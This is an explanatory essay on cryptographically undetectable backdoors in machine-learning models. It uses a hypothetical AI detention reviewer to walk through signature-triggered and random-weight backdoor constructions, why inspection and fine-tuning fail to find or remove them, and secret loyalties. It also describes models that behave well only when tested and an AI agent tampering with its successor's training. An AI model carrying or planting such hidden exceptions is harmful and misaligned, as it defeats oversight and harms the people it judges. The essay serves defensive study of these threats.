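# Undetectable backdoors and the limits of verifying an AI system from its weights

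## Hidden exceptions in a model that enforces rights

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that makes the model behave differently on inputs containing a secret feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. Researchers have built and searched for backdoors by trial and error since the late 2010s. Since 2022, cryptographers have also proved theorems about them. According to some of these theorems, no inspection of feasible length can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to all its weights.

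Suppose a country passes a law under which no detention order takes effect until an AI system, the detention reviewer, approves it. The reviewer reads the order, the evidence and the legal basis, and answers "approve" or "refuse". In years of use, it has refused unlawful orders no matter who signed them. But it also approves any order, lawful or not, that carries a certain mark, perhaps an odd choice of digits in the case number. Only one party knows how to write the mark, and nobody else would notice it. The reviewer therefore has a hidden exception, a class of cases in which a model that enforces rights secretly does not apply its rule. If a court obtained a complete copy of the reviewer, could anyone certify that it has no such exception?

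### What an inspector can see

The reviewer is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the answers come out right. Nobody writes the legal rule into the network as a line of code, so there is no such line to read afterwards. Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights and the order of the data. This randomness is one of the places where a backdoor can hide.

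A model that sorts inputs into fixed categories is a classifier. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives the example of a network that takes credit reports and income histories and outputs "approve" or "deny". The detention reviewer does the same with detention orders, so it is a classifier even if it also gives reasons.

The loan case comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that founded the theory. It imagines a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm keeps a backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder produce triggers. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan. The altered digits are the trigger for that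 one application, and the firm uses the key to work out the right digits for the next customer.

How much an inspector can find out depends on access. With black-box access the inspector can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access the inspector sees the full description of the model, including every weight. (Security researchers often use the same two terms for what the attacker can see. Here they always describe the inspector.)

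### Why random testing misses a secret mark

The obvious check needs only black-box access: try the reviewer on a large number of orders and look for wrong answers. Let p be the share of orders in the tester's pool on which the exception changes the answer, and let the tester draw N orders independently. One draw misses the exception with probability 1 − p, and all N miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of hitting it at least once is therefore

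1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Random testing works very well against a crude exception. Suppose the reviewer approves unlawful orders from one small district, and such orders make up one in ten thousand of the pool, so p = 10⁻⁴. A sample of N = 10⁵ orders will contain ten of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. The tester needs to know the right answer for every order in the sample, which is expensive, but there is no mathematical obstacle. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, distinguishes this kind of tampering from the more powerful goal of being able to flip the answer on any input at will. Its example is a model that misclassifies everyone from a particular zip code.

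Now suppose the trigger is a pattern of 128 binary digits. An order matches it by accident with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so a billion tests would hit it with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. At a billion tests per second, the tester would need about 7 × 10²¹ years to have an even chance of hitting it.

A clean run of N tests still limits how large p can be. If p were above roughly 3/N, the tester would have found a case with at least 95% probability, so a billion clean tests put p below about three in a billion. But this bound applies only to orders drawn the way the tester drew them. The holder of the key can write the mark on any order they choose, so an exception that is extremely rare in the test pool can still determine the outcome of every case they care about.

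### Efficient inspectors and hard problems

A good tester would go beyond random sampling. They might choose each order based on the previous answers, or obtain the weights and examine the network's internals. Proving that all such methods fail, including ones nobody has invented yet, requires first defining what counts as a method.

By cryptographers' standard definition, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for a secret of size n the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. The algorithm may make random choices. Trying all 2ⁿ possible values of an n-digit binary secret is therefore not efficient.

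Any inspector can sometimes guess right, so the theory also has to allow for very small advantages. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse power of n, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n³ is not. This threshold is used because an efficient inspector can repeat an attempt only polynomially many times, which is never enough to turn a negligible chance into a useful one.

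Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time algorithm answers "yes" with the same probability, up to a negligible difference, whichever distribution its sample comes from. The distributions can still be very different. For example, a program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into 1,000 random-looking bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. An inspector with unlimited time could list them all and use the list to recognize the program's output, because a truly random string would almost never be on it. But if the program is a good pseudorandom generator, no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing.

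Statistical indistinguishability holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. It is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to whole models, including their weights. If the distributions of honest and backdoored models are within distance ε of each other, no algorithm can tell them apart with an advantage greater than ε. For example, if ε is 0.01 and a coin toss decides which kind of model the inspector receives, the inspector will identify it correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

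A backdoor is computationally undetectable when no polynomial-time algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. It is statistically undetectable when the two distributions of models are so close that even a test with unlimited computation can beat guessing by at most a stated small amount.

The computational kind rests on hardness assumptions, which are unproved premises that certain computational problems have no efficient solution. The most basic is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since computing the product is fast and recovering the primes from it appears to take far longer. Some backdoors need only this assumption. Others need a more specific one, such as that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can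 solve certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If an assumption turns out to be false, the proofs that depend on it no longer hold, and the algorithm that disproved it might also detect the backdoors. The proofs also describe what happens as n grows, but don't establish how large n must be before a particular inspector can't detect a backdoor in a particular reviewer.

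### The formal definition

Goldwasser and colleagues state the definition using three algorithms, for a classifier that answers either +1 (say, "approve") or −1 ("refuse").

- Train is the honest training algorithm. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor also draws examples from D. It returns a classifier h* and a backdoor key bk.
- Activate takes an input x and the key bk, and returns an input x′ that lies within a fixed distance γ of x and gets the opposite answer: h*(x′) = −h*(x).

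The flip has to work for every x in some specified set, which in the strongest constructions contains all inputs. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D and every polynomial-time algorithm A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h*) = 1]| is negligible in n

where n, the security parameter, is roughly the size of the secret. If A receives the complete description of the model, the backdoor is white-box undetectable. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues hand A the training data as well. If A can only submit inputs and read the answers, the backdoor is black-box undetectable, which is a much weaker property. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker one still, for an inspector who sees nothing but averages such as the overall error rate. That is about the position of a citizen reading a published accuracy table.

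In the running example, x is an unlawful order that the reviewer refuses, and x′ is the same order with a few characters changed, which the reviewer approves. The definition is somewhat stronger than a corrupt official needs. Under it, the key holder can also turn approvals into refusals, and x′ stays close to x, so a clerk comparing the two versions might see nothing odd.

The phrase "with respect to Train" is easy to overlook. Undetectability compares two ways of producing a model, so it has no meaning until someone specifies the honest one. If Train produces accurate reviewers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise a simple accuracy check would separate them. Triggered orders must therefore be vanishingly rare in the ordinary data. But if Train produces reviewers that often miss expired warrants, for example, an undetectably backdoored reviewer will often miss them as well. Knowing that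 a model is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the honest procedure is good. A developer who says only "we trained it our own way" has given the inspector nothing to compare the weights with.

If a training procedure admits a white-box undetectable backdoor, the court can't rely on a fast program that checks only a reviewer's weights. Suppose such a program passes 99% of honestly trained reviewers. It must also pass at least 99% of backdoored ones, less a negligible amount, because otherwise it would be an efficient algorithm for telling the two apart, and by definition none exists. The program could instead fail almost every reviewer, including honest ones, but then its certificate would be useless. A useful certifier therefore needs something beyond the weights, such as a trustworthy record of the training or permission to alter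 the model before anyone uses it.

Better training does not solve this problem. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, and much research aims to train classifiers that have none. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if a method that did this perfectly also allowed an undetectable backdoor, there would be a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient algorithm could distinguish it from the perfectly robust one. So nobody can certify robustness from the classifier alone.

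Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, black-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure. Their construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. Their white-box results cover two kinds of small network with a single hidden layer. A real detention reviewer would be far bigger and more complicated than either, so how much of the argument applies to it depends on the details of the constructions.

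### Five tasks that are easy to confuse

People speak of "finding the backdoor" as if it were one job. There are at least five, and a proof that one is hopeless can leave the others open:

- detecting that the model has a backdoor at all;
- eliciting it, that is, producing an input that sets it off;
- reconstructing the trigger rule, so that one knows which inputs set it off in general;
- recognising a trigger when it arrives during ordinary use;
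- removing the behaviour, whether or not anyone has found it.

In the signature-based construction, an inspector who opens the model may well see that it contains extra machinery. Yet Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure without the key, even one that reads all the weights, can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. A court in that position would know that the model has a backdoor but could not feasibly produce an input that triggers it.

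A tester may find an unlawful order that the reviewer approves and still not know whether anyone planted the fault. Classifiers have natural adversarial examples, which anyone who looks hard enough can exploit. One wrong approval is evidence that the reviewer makes mistakes, but it isn't enough to accuse someone of planting the fault.

Reconstructing the trigger matters most after a scandal, when investigators have several marked orders and want to find which other cases the mark has affected, or to demonstrate the mechanism on a new order. Some backdoors prevent that demonstration. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing any feasible number of triggered inputs does not help an observer without the key make a new one. Their signature-based backdoor has this property. Their white-box backdoors do not, because the trigger is the key itself, added to the input, so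 anyone with the original and marked versions of a single order can recover the key by comparing them.

Recognising a trigger when it is used is a different problem, because the defender has the triggered input. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a check that relies on triggers being rare. The defender changes the incoming order slightly in many ways and runs the reviewer on each copy. If nearly all the copies get "refuse" and the original got "approve", the approval depends on the original's exact wording. But the defender must decide beforehand how large the changes should be, and whoever plants the backdoor can design a trigger to survive any fixed choice.

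A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 results, compared this to hand sanitizer, which works whether or not your hands are dirty. If the mark can only be in the case number, for instance, a clerk can assign a new random case number to every order before the reviewer reads it. A defender who does not know where the mark is has to change much more of the input, or retrain the model, and risks making the reviewer worse at reviewing orders.

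For the detention reviewer, the choice of task depends on what assurance someone wants. Certifying that the model's weights contain no hidden exception is a detection task, so the impossibility results apply directly. A government that only wants to be sure no exception will ever work could use recognition or removal instead, without needing to learn whether the model had one.

### Who might plant an exception

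In the 2022 work, the threat to the bank was a dishonest contractor, but others could also tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of how someone might secretly tamper with American AI systems, consider nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They rate nation-states as the most likely attackers. An intruder could train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the genuine one, without corrupting the original training. Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. An AI agent that helps to build the next model might tamper with its training to pass on its own aims. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, adds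 that several of these attackers could act together.

Banerjee and Aarne mostly picture a government as the victim. With a detention reviewer, the government may instead be the attacker, since the people who sign detention orders have the most reason to want an exception and may also commission the system.

The most worrying version of the problem is a secret loyalty. A model has one when someone has intentionally made it advance the interests of a particular actor, its principal, without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. This definition comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues written for the machine-learning conference ICML. It excludes open loyalties, such as a published instruction to favour the developer's products, because critics and regulators can at least argue about those. It also excludes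 accidental misalignment that serves nobody in particular.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two scales on which Kwon and colleagues place such models. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a narrow trigger that the attacker chose in advance to a continuous assessment of every situation. The second is how freely the model then acts, from one fixed action to whatever it judges most useful to its principal. The reviewer with the secret mark is at the narrow end of both scales, because its only trigger is the mark and its only response is to approve. A reviewer at the broad end would instead work out from the file whether the detainee is a rival or an ally of its principal. It would approve a weak order against a rival, refuse a sound one against an ally, and behave properly whenever the case looked like a test.

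The two ends call for different defences. The formal definition above fits the narrow end, where there is a key and an Activate algorithm. An always-active loyalty has neither, and it affects many more cases, so p is larger and ordinary testing is more likely to detect it. Kwon and colleagues also argue that defenders can use the fact that a loyalty must be to someone. An auditor can list plausible principals, give the reviewer the same order with only the detainee's affiliation changed, and compare the answers. A model clever enough to notice the audit could defeat this test. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme for an attacker in this way, but might soon be able to.

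In January 2026, Forethought believed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day. By May, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who did not know the principal could hardly tell models with a narrow loyalty from ordinary ones, although a check of the training data did pick out the planted examples. Narrow training alone hid these loyalties, without cryptography. Someone who plants a loyalty using cryptography can guarantee that black-box audits will fail, most simply by making the trigger a digital signature.

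## A trigger protected by a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues can add their signature-based backdoor to any finished classifier without access to its training data. They leave the original model unchanged and place a small circuit beside it that checks every input for a secret mark. The circuit passes on the original model's answer unless it finds the mark, which is almost always absent, in which case it substitutes its own answer. They begin with a simpler version that uses a checksum, then use signatures to fix its weaknesses.

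### The checksum version

A checksum is a short value computed from a longer piece of data, usually to catch copying errors. A detention order can be represented as a string of d bits. Whoever plants the backdoor divides the positions into n blocks of nearly equal size and picks a random secret string v of n bits. The circuit computes a checksum of the order by checking whether each block contains an even or odd number of ones. If the results match v in all n blocks, the circuit replaces the model's usual answer with the one encoded in a designated bit of the order, say 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse".

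A given order matches v in any one block with probability 1/2, so it matches in all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an n of about 2,048, which is far smaller than d but large enough that no tester will ever find a matching order by accident. Someone who knows v can easily mark an order by flipping any one bit in each block where the count is wrong. This takes at most n flips, plus one for the designated bit.

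This version defeats random testing, but it has two defects. Anyone who examines the network can see the circuit, read v from it and mark orders. An outsider can also learn to mark orders without opening the model, because every marked order satisfies the same n even-or-odd conditions. These are linear equations, so someone who collects enough varied marked orders can solve for them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the same weakness in a backdoor that opens on a single secret value, which anyone can reuse after seeing it once. Both backdoors use the same secret to make a mark and to check it.

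### Signing an order

Digital signatures use different keys for making marks and checking them. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Gen produces a signing key sk, which its owner keeps secret, and a verification key vk, which anyone may see.
- Sign takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ.
- Verify takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects.

Phone makers protect software updates with digital signatures. Every phone holds the verification key and can check an update, but only the manufacturer can sign one.

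In the security definition, the attacker gets vk and may request signatures on as many messages of their choice as they have time for. They win if they produce a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that they did not receive from a request. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every polynomial-time attacker wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that even a new valid signature on a message that was already signed counts as a win.

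To build the backdoor, read every order as x = (w, y, σ), where σ is a stretch of n bits, y is a single bit and w is everything else. In an ordinary order, the bits in the σ position are just part of the file, and they practically never form a valid signature. The Backdoor algorithm runs Train to get an honest model h, draws a pair of keys and returns the model h*:

h*(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

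h*(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The backdoor key is sk. To activate the backdoor, the key's holder sets y to 0 for "approve" or 1 for "refuse", signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the σ position. The marked order differs from the original in at most n + 1 bits.

That is a small change even compared with ordinary adversarial examples. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues argue geometrically that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of random d-bit inputs, nearly every input is within roughly √d bit flips of one it gets wrong. For a case file of 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 flips, whereas a common type of signature needs 512 bits, however long the file is. The comparison is only rough because the geometric argument assumes that the input bits are independent, which they aren't in a legal document.

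Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tested this kind of backdoor on image classifiers, running the signature check as a separate block next to the network. On a benchmark of small photographs, the clean network classified 92.26% of the test images correctly. The backdoored system classified 92.29% correctly when the mark was in the wrong place and 0.80% when the mark was valid. On the larger ImageNet benchmark, accuracy was 80.11% for both the clean network and the backdoored system with invalid marks, and 1.03% with valid marks. A single wrong pixel kept the backdoor from activating.

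These experiments also show how much space a mark needs. Signatures in the widely used Ed25519 scheme take 64 bytes. Dilithium2 signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers, take 2,420 bytes and did not fit into the small photographs. Even an Ed25519 signature would be about 155 decimal digits long, which is too long for a detention order's case number but would easily fit in a scanned attachment.

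### Why finding a trigger means forging a signature

The proof is a reduction that turns any efficient method for finding triggers into an efficient method for forging signatures. Finding a trigger is therefore infeasible as long as forging signatures is.

Suppose an inspector A receives the full description of h*, including every weight, and has a non-negligible chance of finding an order on which h* and h disagree. A forger could then use A as follows:

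1. The forger starts with a verification key vk and does not know the matching signing key.
2. They run Train to get an honest model h, and build h* from h and vk. This step does not need sk.
3. They give h* to A. It comes from exactly the distribution that Backdoor would have produced, so A succeeds as often as usual.
4. A returns an order (w, y, σ) on which h* and h disagree. By the definition of h*, they can disagree only where Verify accepts. So σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and the forger obtained it without ever requesting a signature.

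All of this takes polynomial time, so if the scheme is unforgeable, A can't exist. Reading the weights doesn't help A, because they contain only vk, which is safe to publish. An inspector could work out the rule that triggers the exception and still be unable to write an order that satisfies it. Such orders exist, and someone with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every possible σ.

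Black-box undetectability follows quickly. A tester who submits orders and reads the answers gets identical answers from h and h* unless one of the orders happens to carry a valid signature. Therefore

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h*) = 1]| ≤ Pr[A submits an order with a valid signature]

where A is now a tester with black-box access. The right-hand side is negligible, since otherwise a forger could run the tester, check each submitted order with vk and keep the one that passes.

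The bound assumes the tester learns only the answers, but a real tester could also time them. When Ngo and colleagues hid Dilithium2 signatures in ImageNet pictures, extracting the signature and message took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest network took to classify the picture. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and the researchers expect better engineering to reduce it. Still, a court that can only query the reviewer should also measure its response times.

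### The assumption

Under the full theorem, if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then for every training procedure Train there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Moni Naor and Moti Yung in 1989 and John Rompel in 1990 showed how to build signatures from one-way functions, and Rompel proved that one-way functions are both necessary and sufficient for secure signatures. The theorem therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist. Bogdanov and colleagues call this the minimal cryptographic assumption.

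Particular schemes can still fail. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes another recent Anthropic result, an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles cryptographers are designing to resist quantum computers. Neither discovery undermines the theorem, which requires only that some one-way function exists.

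But such a break could matter a great deal for a backdoor already in use. Anyone who broke the signature scheme inside a detention reviewer could read vk from the weights and compute valid triggers. People the planter never intended to help could then use the exception. An honest inspector who could break the scheme could also produce a marked order in court.

### Why marked orders do not help outsiders

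Suppose a defence lawyer has obtained a hundred marked orders. Each is a message with a valid signature, and unforgeability is defined against an attacker who can see many such messages. The lawyer can resubmit any of the hundred unchanged. But the signature covers all of w, so changing the detainee's name or the date makes the signature invalid, and the reviewer judges the order normally.

Goldwasser and colleagues define this formally by comparing a real attacker with an ideal one. Both have h*, but only the real attacker can have orders of their choice marked. Each tries to produce two nearby orders that h* answers differently, and the real attacker may not reuse a marked order they received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient real attacker, there is an efficient ideal attacker who succeeds just as often, up to a negligible difference. The definition has to compare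 attackers because h* may also have natural adversarial examples.

The proof constructs the ideal attacker. This attacker generates a key pair, replaces vk in h* with the new verification key, and runs the real attacker's method on the altered model. Whenever the method needs a marked order, the ideal attacker supplies one using the matching signing key. The method then produces two nearby orders with different answers. Unforgeability rules out a fresh valid signature in that pair, except with negligible probability, so the difference must come from the underlying model h. The same pair therefore works against the original h*, and the ideal attacker has matched the real one without seeing any genuine marked orders.

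Separate keys also create a risk for whoever planted the backdoor. If investigators find the circuit in the weights, they have vk and can run Verify on every order in the archive to list exactly those that carry a valid mark. That list would be strong evidence against whoever held sk, since nobody else could have produced the signatures. With the checksum version, a suspect could say that anyone who had read the weights might have marked the orders.

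### Fine-tuning may leave the exception in place

A government that distrusts a reviewer might hope to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. The standard method, gradient descent, uses a loss function that measures how wrong the model's answers are. It calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats.

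Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive fine-tuning. The people doing the fine-tuning can't produce signed orders, so the circuit rejects every example they use. If its final unit outputs a flat zero whenever it rejects, tiny changes to the weights inside the circuit don't affect the answer, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. The rest of the reviewer could still learn a new detention statute.

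Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general persistence theorem. Any network N with d layers can be rewritten as a network N′ with d + 1 layers that gives the same answer on every input and whose gradient is zero for every loss function. The conversion is fast, and N′ is larger than N by only a constant factor. Gradient descent therefore leaves N′ unchanged, no matter how many steps it runs or what data it uses.

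The construction places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 if the sum is at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit also have no effect, because the three copies always agree. Their sum is therefore 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same answer. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of slightly changing one weight, so the gradient is zero.

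This disproves the general claim that enough gradient descent must eventually disturb a backdoor, but it has limited relevance to a real reviewer. Changing many weights at once, for example by adding random noise, could flip two of the three copies. The proof also requires outputs of exactly 0 or 1, while most modern networks pass graded values between layers. A reviewer rewritten in this way also could not learn anything from fine-tuning, which its owners would notice the first time they tried to update it. The circuit that stays unchanged while the rest of the model learns is a more realistic worry.

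### What the weights give away

The signature backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because the weights of h* include vk and the verification circuit, which honest training would not have put there. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide them, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that an inspector with the weights could examine the circuit directly. The theorem therefore rules out detecting the backdoor by testing or finding a trigger by any search, but an inspector could still search the weights for the key and circuit.

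Verifying a signature normally takes many steps, so a circuit that did it would be conspicuously deep and easier for an inspector to recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by having the signer include a transcript of the whole verification in the signature. The circuit then checks all the steps at once, testing whether each follows from the previous ones, and accepts the signature only if every check passes. Its depth stays constant however long the original procedure was.

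They also work out an example with a signature scheme based on lattices. There, a valid signature is a string of zeros and ones that solves a system of equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Four layers are enough to check it:

1. The first layer multiplies each bit of the message by each bit of the signature.
2. The second forms weighted sums of these products, subtracts the target values, and applies a sine function, which handles the wrapping because it repeats at regular intervals.
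3. The third tests whether each result is close to zero.
4. The fourth confirms that all the tests succeeded.

Goldwasser and colleagues think such a circuit would look much like part of a naturally trained network, but they could not prove it. An inspector who knows what to look for may do better than they expect. Finding the circuit would not be enough to show what it is for, because Ngo and colleagues propose the same kind of check as a watermark that proves ownership, or as a way to admit only authorised users. An inspector who finds one in a detention reviewer would still have to trace whether it can change "refuse" to "approve".

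The detention reviewer would probably be a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic backdoors for transformers. They write the check directly into the weights instead of teaching it to the model through mislabelled examples, as Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. They call the backdoor unelicitable because a defender can't set it off before deployment, even with full access to the weights and automated tools that search for bad behaviour. It also defeats some methods of formal verification, which try to prove properties of a program mathematically. In their experiments, it withstood leading methods for neutralising backdoors. But they describe it as "not completely undetectable in white-box settings",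 and claim only that it can be harder to detect than some earlier designs.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that Goldwasser and colleagues' results concern extracting a trigger from the model and do not address recognising one when it appears in an input.

Suppose a contractor delivers a model that reviews detention orders and has a backdoor triggered by a digital signature. A testing laboratory with access to the weights could study the model for a year and truthfully report that it had found no order that triggered a backdoor. It would have reported the same about a model without one. The court would learn more by having engineers trace which parts of the network can override the model's answer and making the contractor explain each part. If the engineers find the backdoor circuit, they can disconnect it and check the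 archive for orders that carry the trigger.

If they find nothing, the court still can't rule out a backdoor. The contractor may have obfuscated the verification step, or used a different backdoor that can't be detected even from the weights if certain lattice problems are hard to solve. But the government decides the format of an order. An Ed25519 signature needs 512 bits that the author of the order can set freely, and a strict enough format would not leave room for them.

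## A backdoor planted in the random starting weights

The signature backdoor leaves a circuit in the weights, where an inspector may find it. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor that adds no circuit. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The resulting network has the right size and shape, and its weights look as random as they should. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient inspector can detect the tampering, even when given the training data and the random numbers.

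### Random Fourier Features

The construction works for one kind of network. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced Random Fourier Features in 2007 as a fast approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples and become slow when there are many of them. Suppose a simple detention reviewer turns each order into a list of d numbers, x. It computes m features of the order,

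φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

and answers with the sign of their weighted sum,

h(x) = sgn(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x))

where +1 again means "approve". The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is what you get by multiplying gᵢ and x entry by entry and adding up the results.

Each gᵢ is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training never changes these numbers and sets only the weights w₁ to wₘ, so most of the network is random. With 64 input numbers and 1,200 features, the trainer draws 78,000 numbers and learns 1,200. Training can use any method that learns to separate two classes with a weighted sum, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

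The backdoor exploits the periodicity of the cosine. The quantity ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is measured in turns around a circle, so adding whole turns leaves the cosine unchanged and adding half a turn reverses its sign.

### Gaussian vectors with a secret direction

In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector (a list of standard normal draws) and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either z is random and has nothing to do with y, or

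z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which.

In a variant of the problem, someone publishes only the vectors y for which z was close to a fixed value, and leaves out z itself. These vectors cluster at regular intervals of 1/γ along s, but still follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution in every direction perpendicular to s. Plotted as points, they form a stack of thin parallel sheets, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

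Bruna and colleagues kept the vectors with z near 0. Goldwasser and colleagues keep those with z near 1/2. Their backdoor key bk is the direction s multiplied by γ, so every vector g that they draw satisfies

⟨g, bk⟩ ≈ k + 1/2

for some whole number k, which differs from one vector to the next. They also make the key sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. An honest g has no such pattern. If the key has ten non-zero entries, its length is 2√10, or about 6.3, and for honest vectors ⟨g, bk⟩ is a normal variable with that standard deviation. Its fractional part could be anything.

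To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a key bk, draws every gᵢ from the Gaussian pancakes distribution instead of the ordinary Gaussian, and follows the rest of the procedure as prescribed. To mark an order x, the key holder adds the key, giving x′ = x + bk.

### A worked example

In a toy example, the reviewer has two input numbers and three features. The key is bk = (1, 2), an unlawful order is x = (0.4, 0.3), and the marked order is x′ = (1.4, 2.3).

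| Feature | g | b | w | ⟨g, bk⟩ | Turns for x | Cosine for x | Turns for x′ | Cosine for x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.60 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 3.60 | −0.81 |
| 2 | (−1.1, −0.2) | 0.80 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.20 | 0.31 |
| 3 | (1.3, −0.4) | 0.55 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.45 | −0.95 |

The key moves the first feature forward by two and a half turns, the second back by one and a half, and the third forward by half a turn. Whole turns have no effect, and the remaining half turn reverses each feature's sign. When every feature changes sign, the weighted sum does too, whatever the learned weights are. The sum is −0.41 for the original order, so the reviewer refuses it, and +0.41 for the marked one, so the reviewer approves it.

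The real projections are only close to half-integers. If ⟨g₁, bk⟩ were 2.48 instead of 2.5, the first cosine for x′ would be −0.88 and the sum would be 0.38, which still means "approve". Small errors can change the result only when the original sum is very close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that this sum never comes closer to zero than some inverse power of m, and make the pancakes thin enough that the errors can't add up to that much.

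### The theorem and the lattice problems behind it

Under that assumption about the sums, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any data distribution and any whole number c, adding bk flips the answer on every input, except with negligible probability. The key changes at most d^(1/c) of the d numbers and has length 2d^(1/2c). When d is one million and c = 3, it changes at most 100 numbers and has length 20. The backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to honest Random Fourier Features training if at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. One is deciding whether a lattice's shortest non-zero vector is below a given length or well above it. The other is finding a full set of short lattice vectors that point in independent directions.

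The proof is again a reduction. Suppose an inspector could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Someone who wanted to know whether a set of vectors was Gaussian or pancakes could use them as a hidden layer, learn the weights w honestly, and show the inspector the finished network. Gaussian vectors would produce exactly an honest network and pancakes exactly a backdoored one, so the inspector's verdict would identify the vectors and solve CLWE. Bruna and colleagues had already shown that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems in the worst case, meaning for every lattice and not just for typical ones. No efficient inspector can therefore detect the backdoor unless quantum computers can efficiently solve these problems for even the hardest lattices.

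A client might demand proof that the trainer ran the correct algorithm on the correct data. A backdoored model would still pass this check unless someone also certified the random numbers used to set the starting weights.

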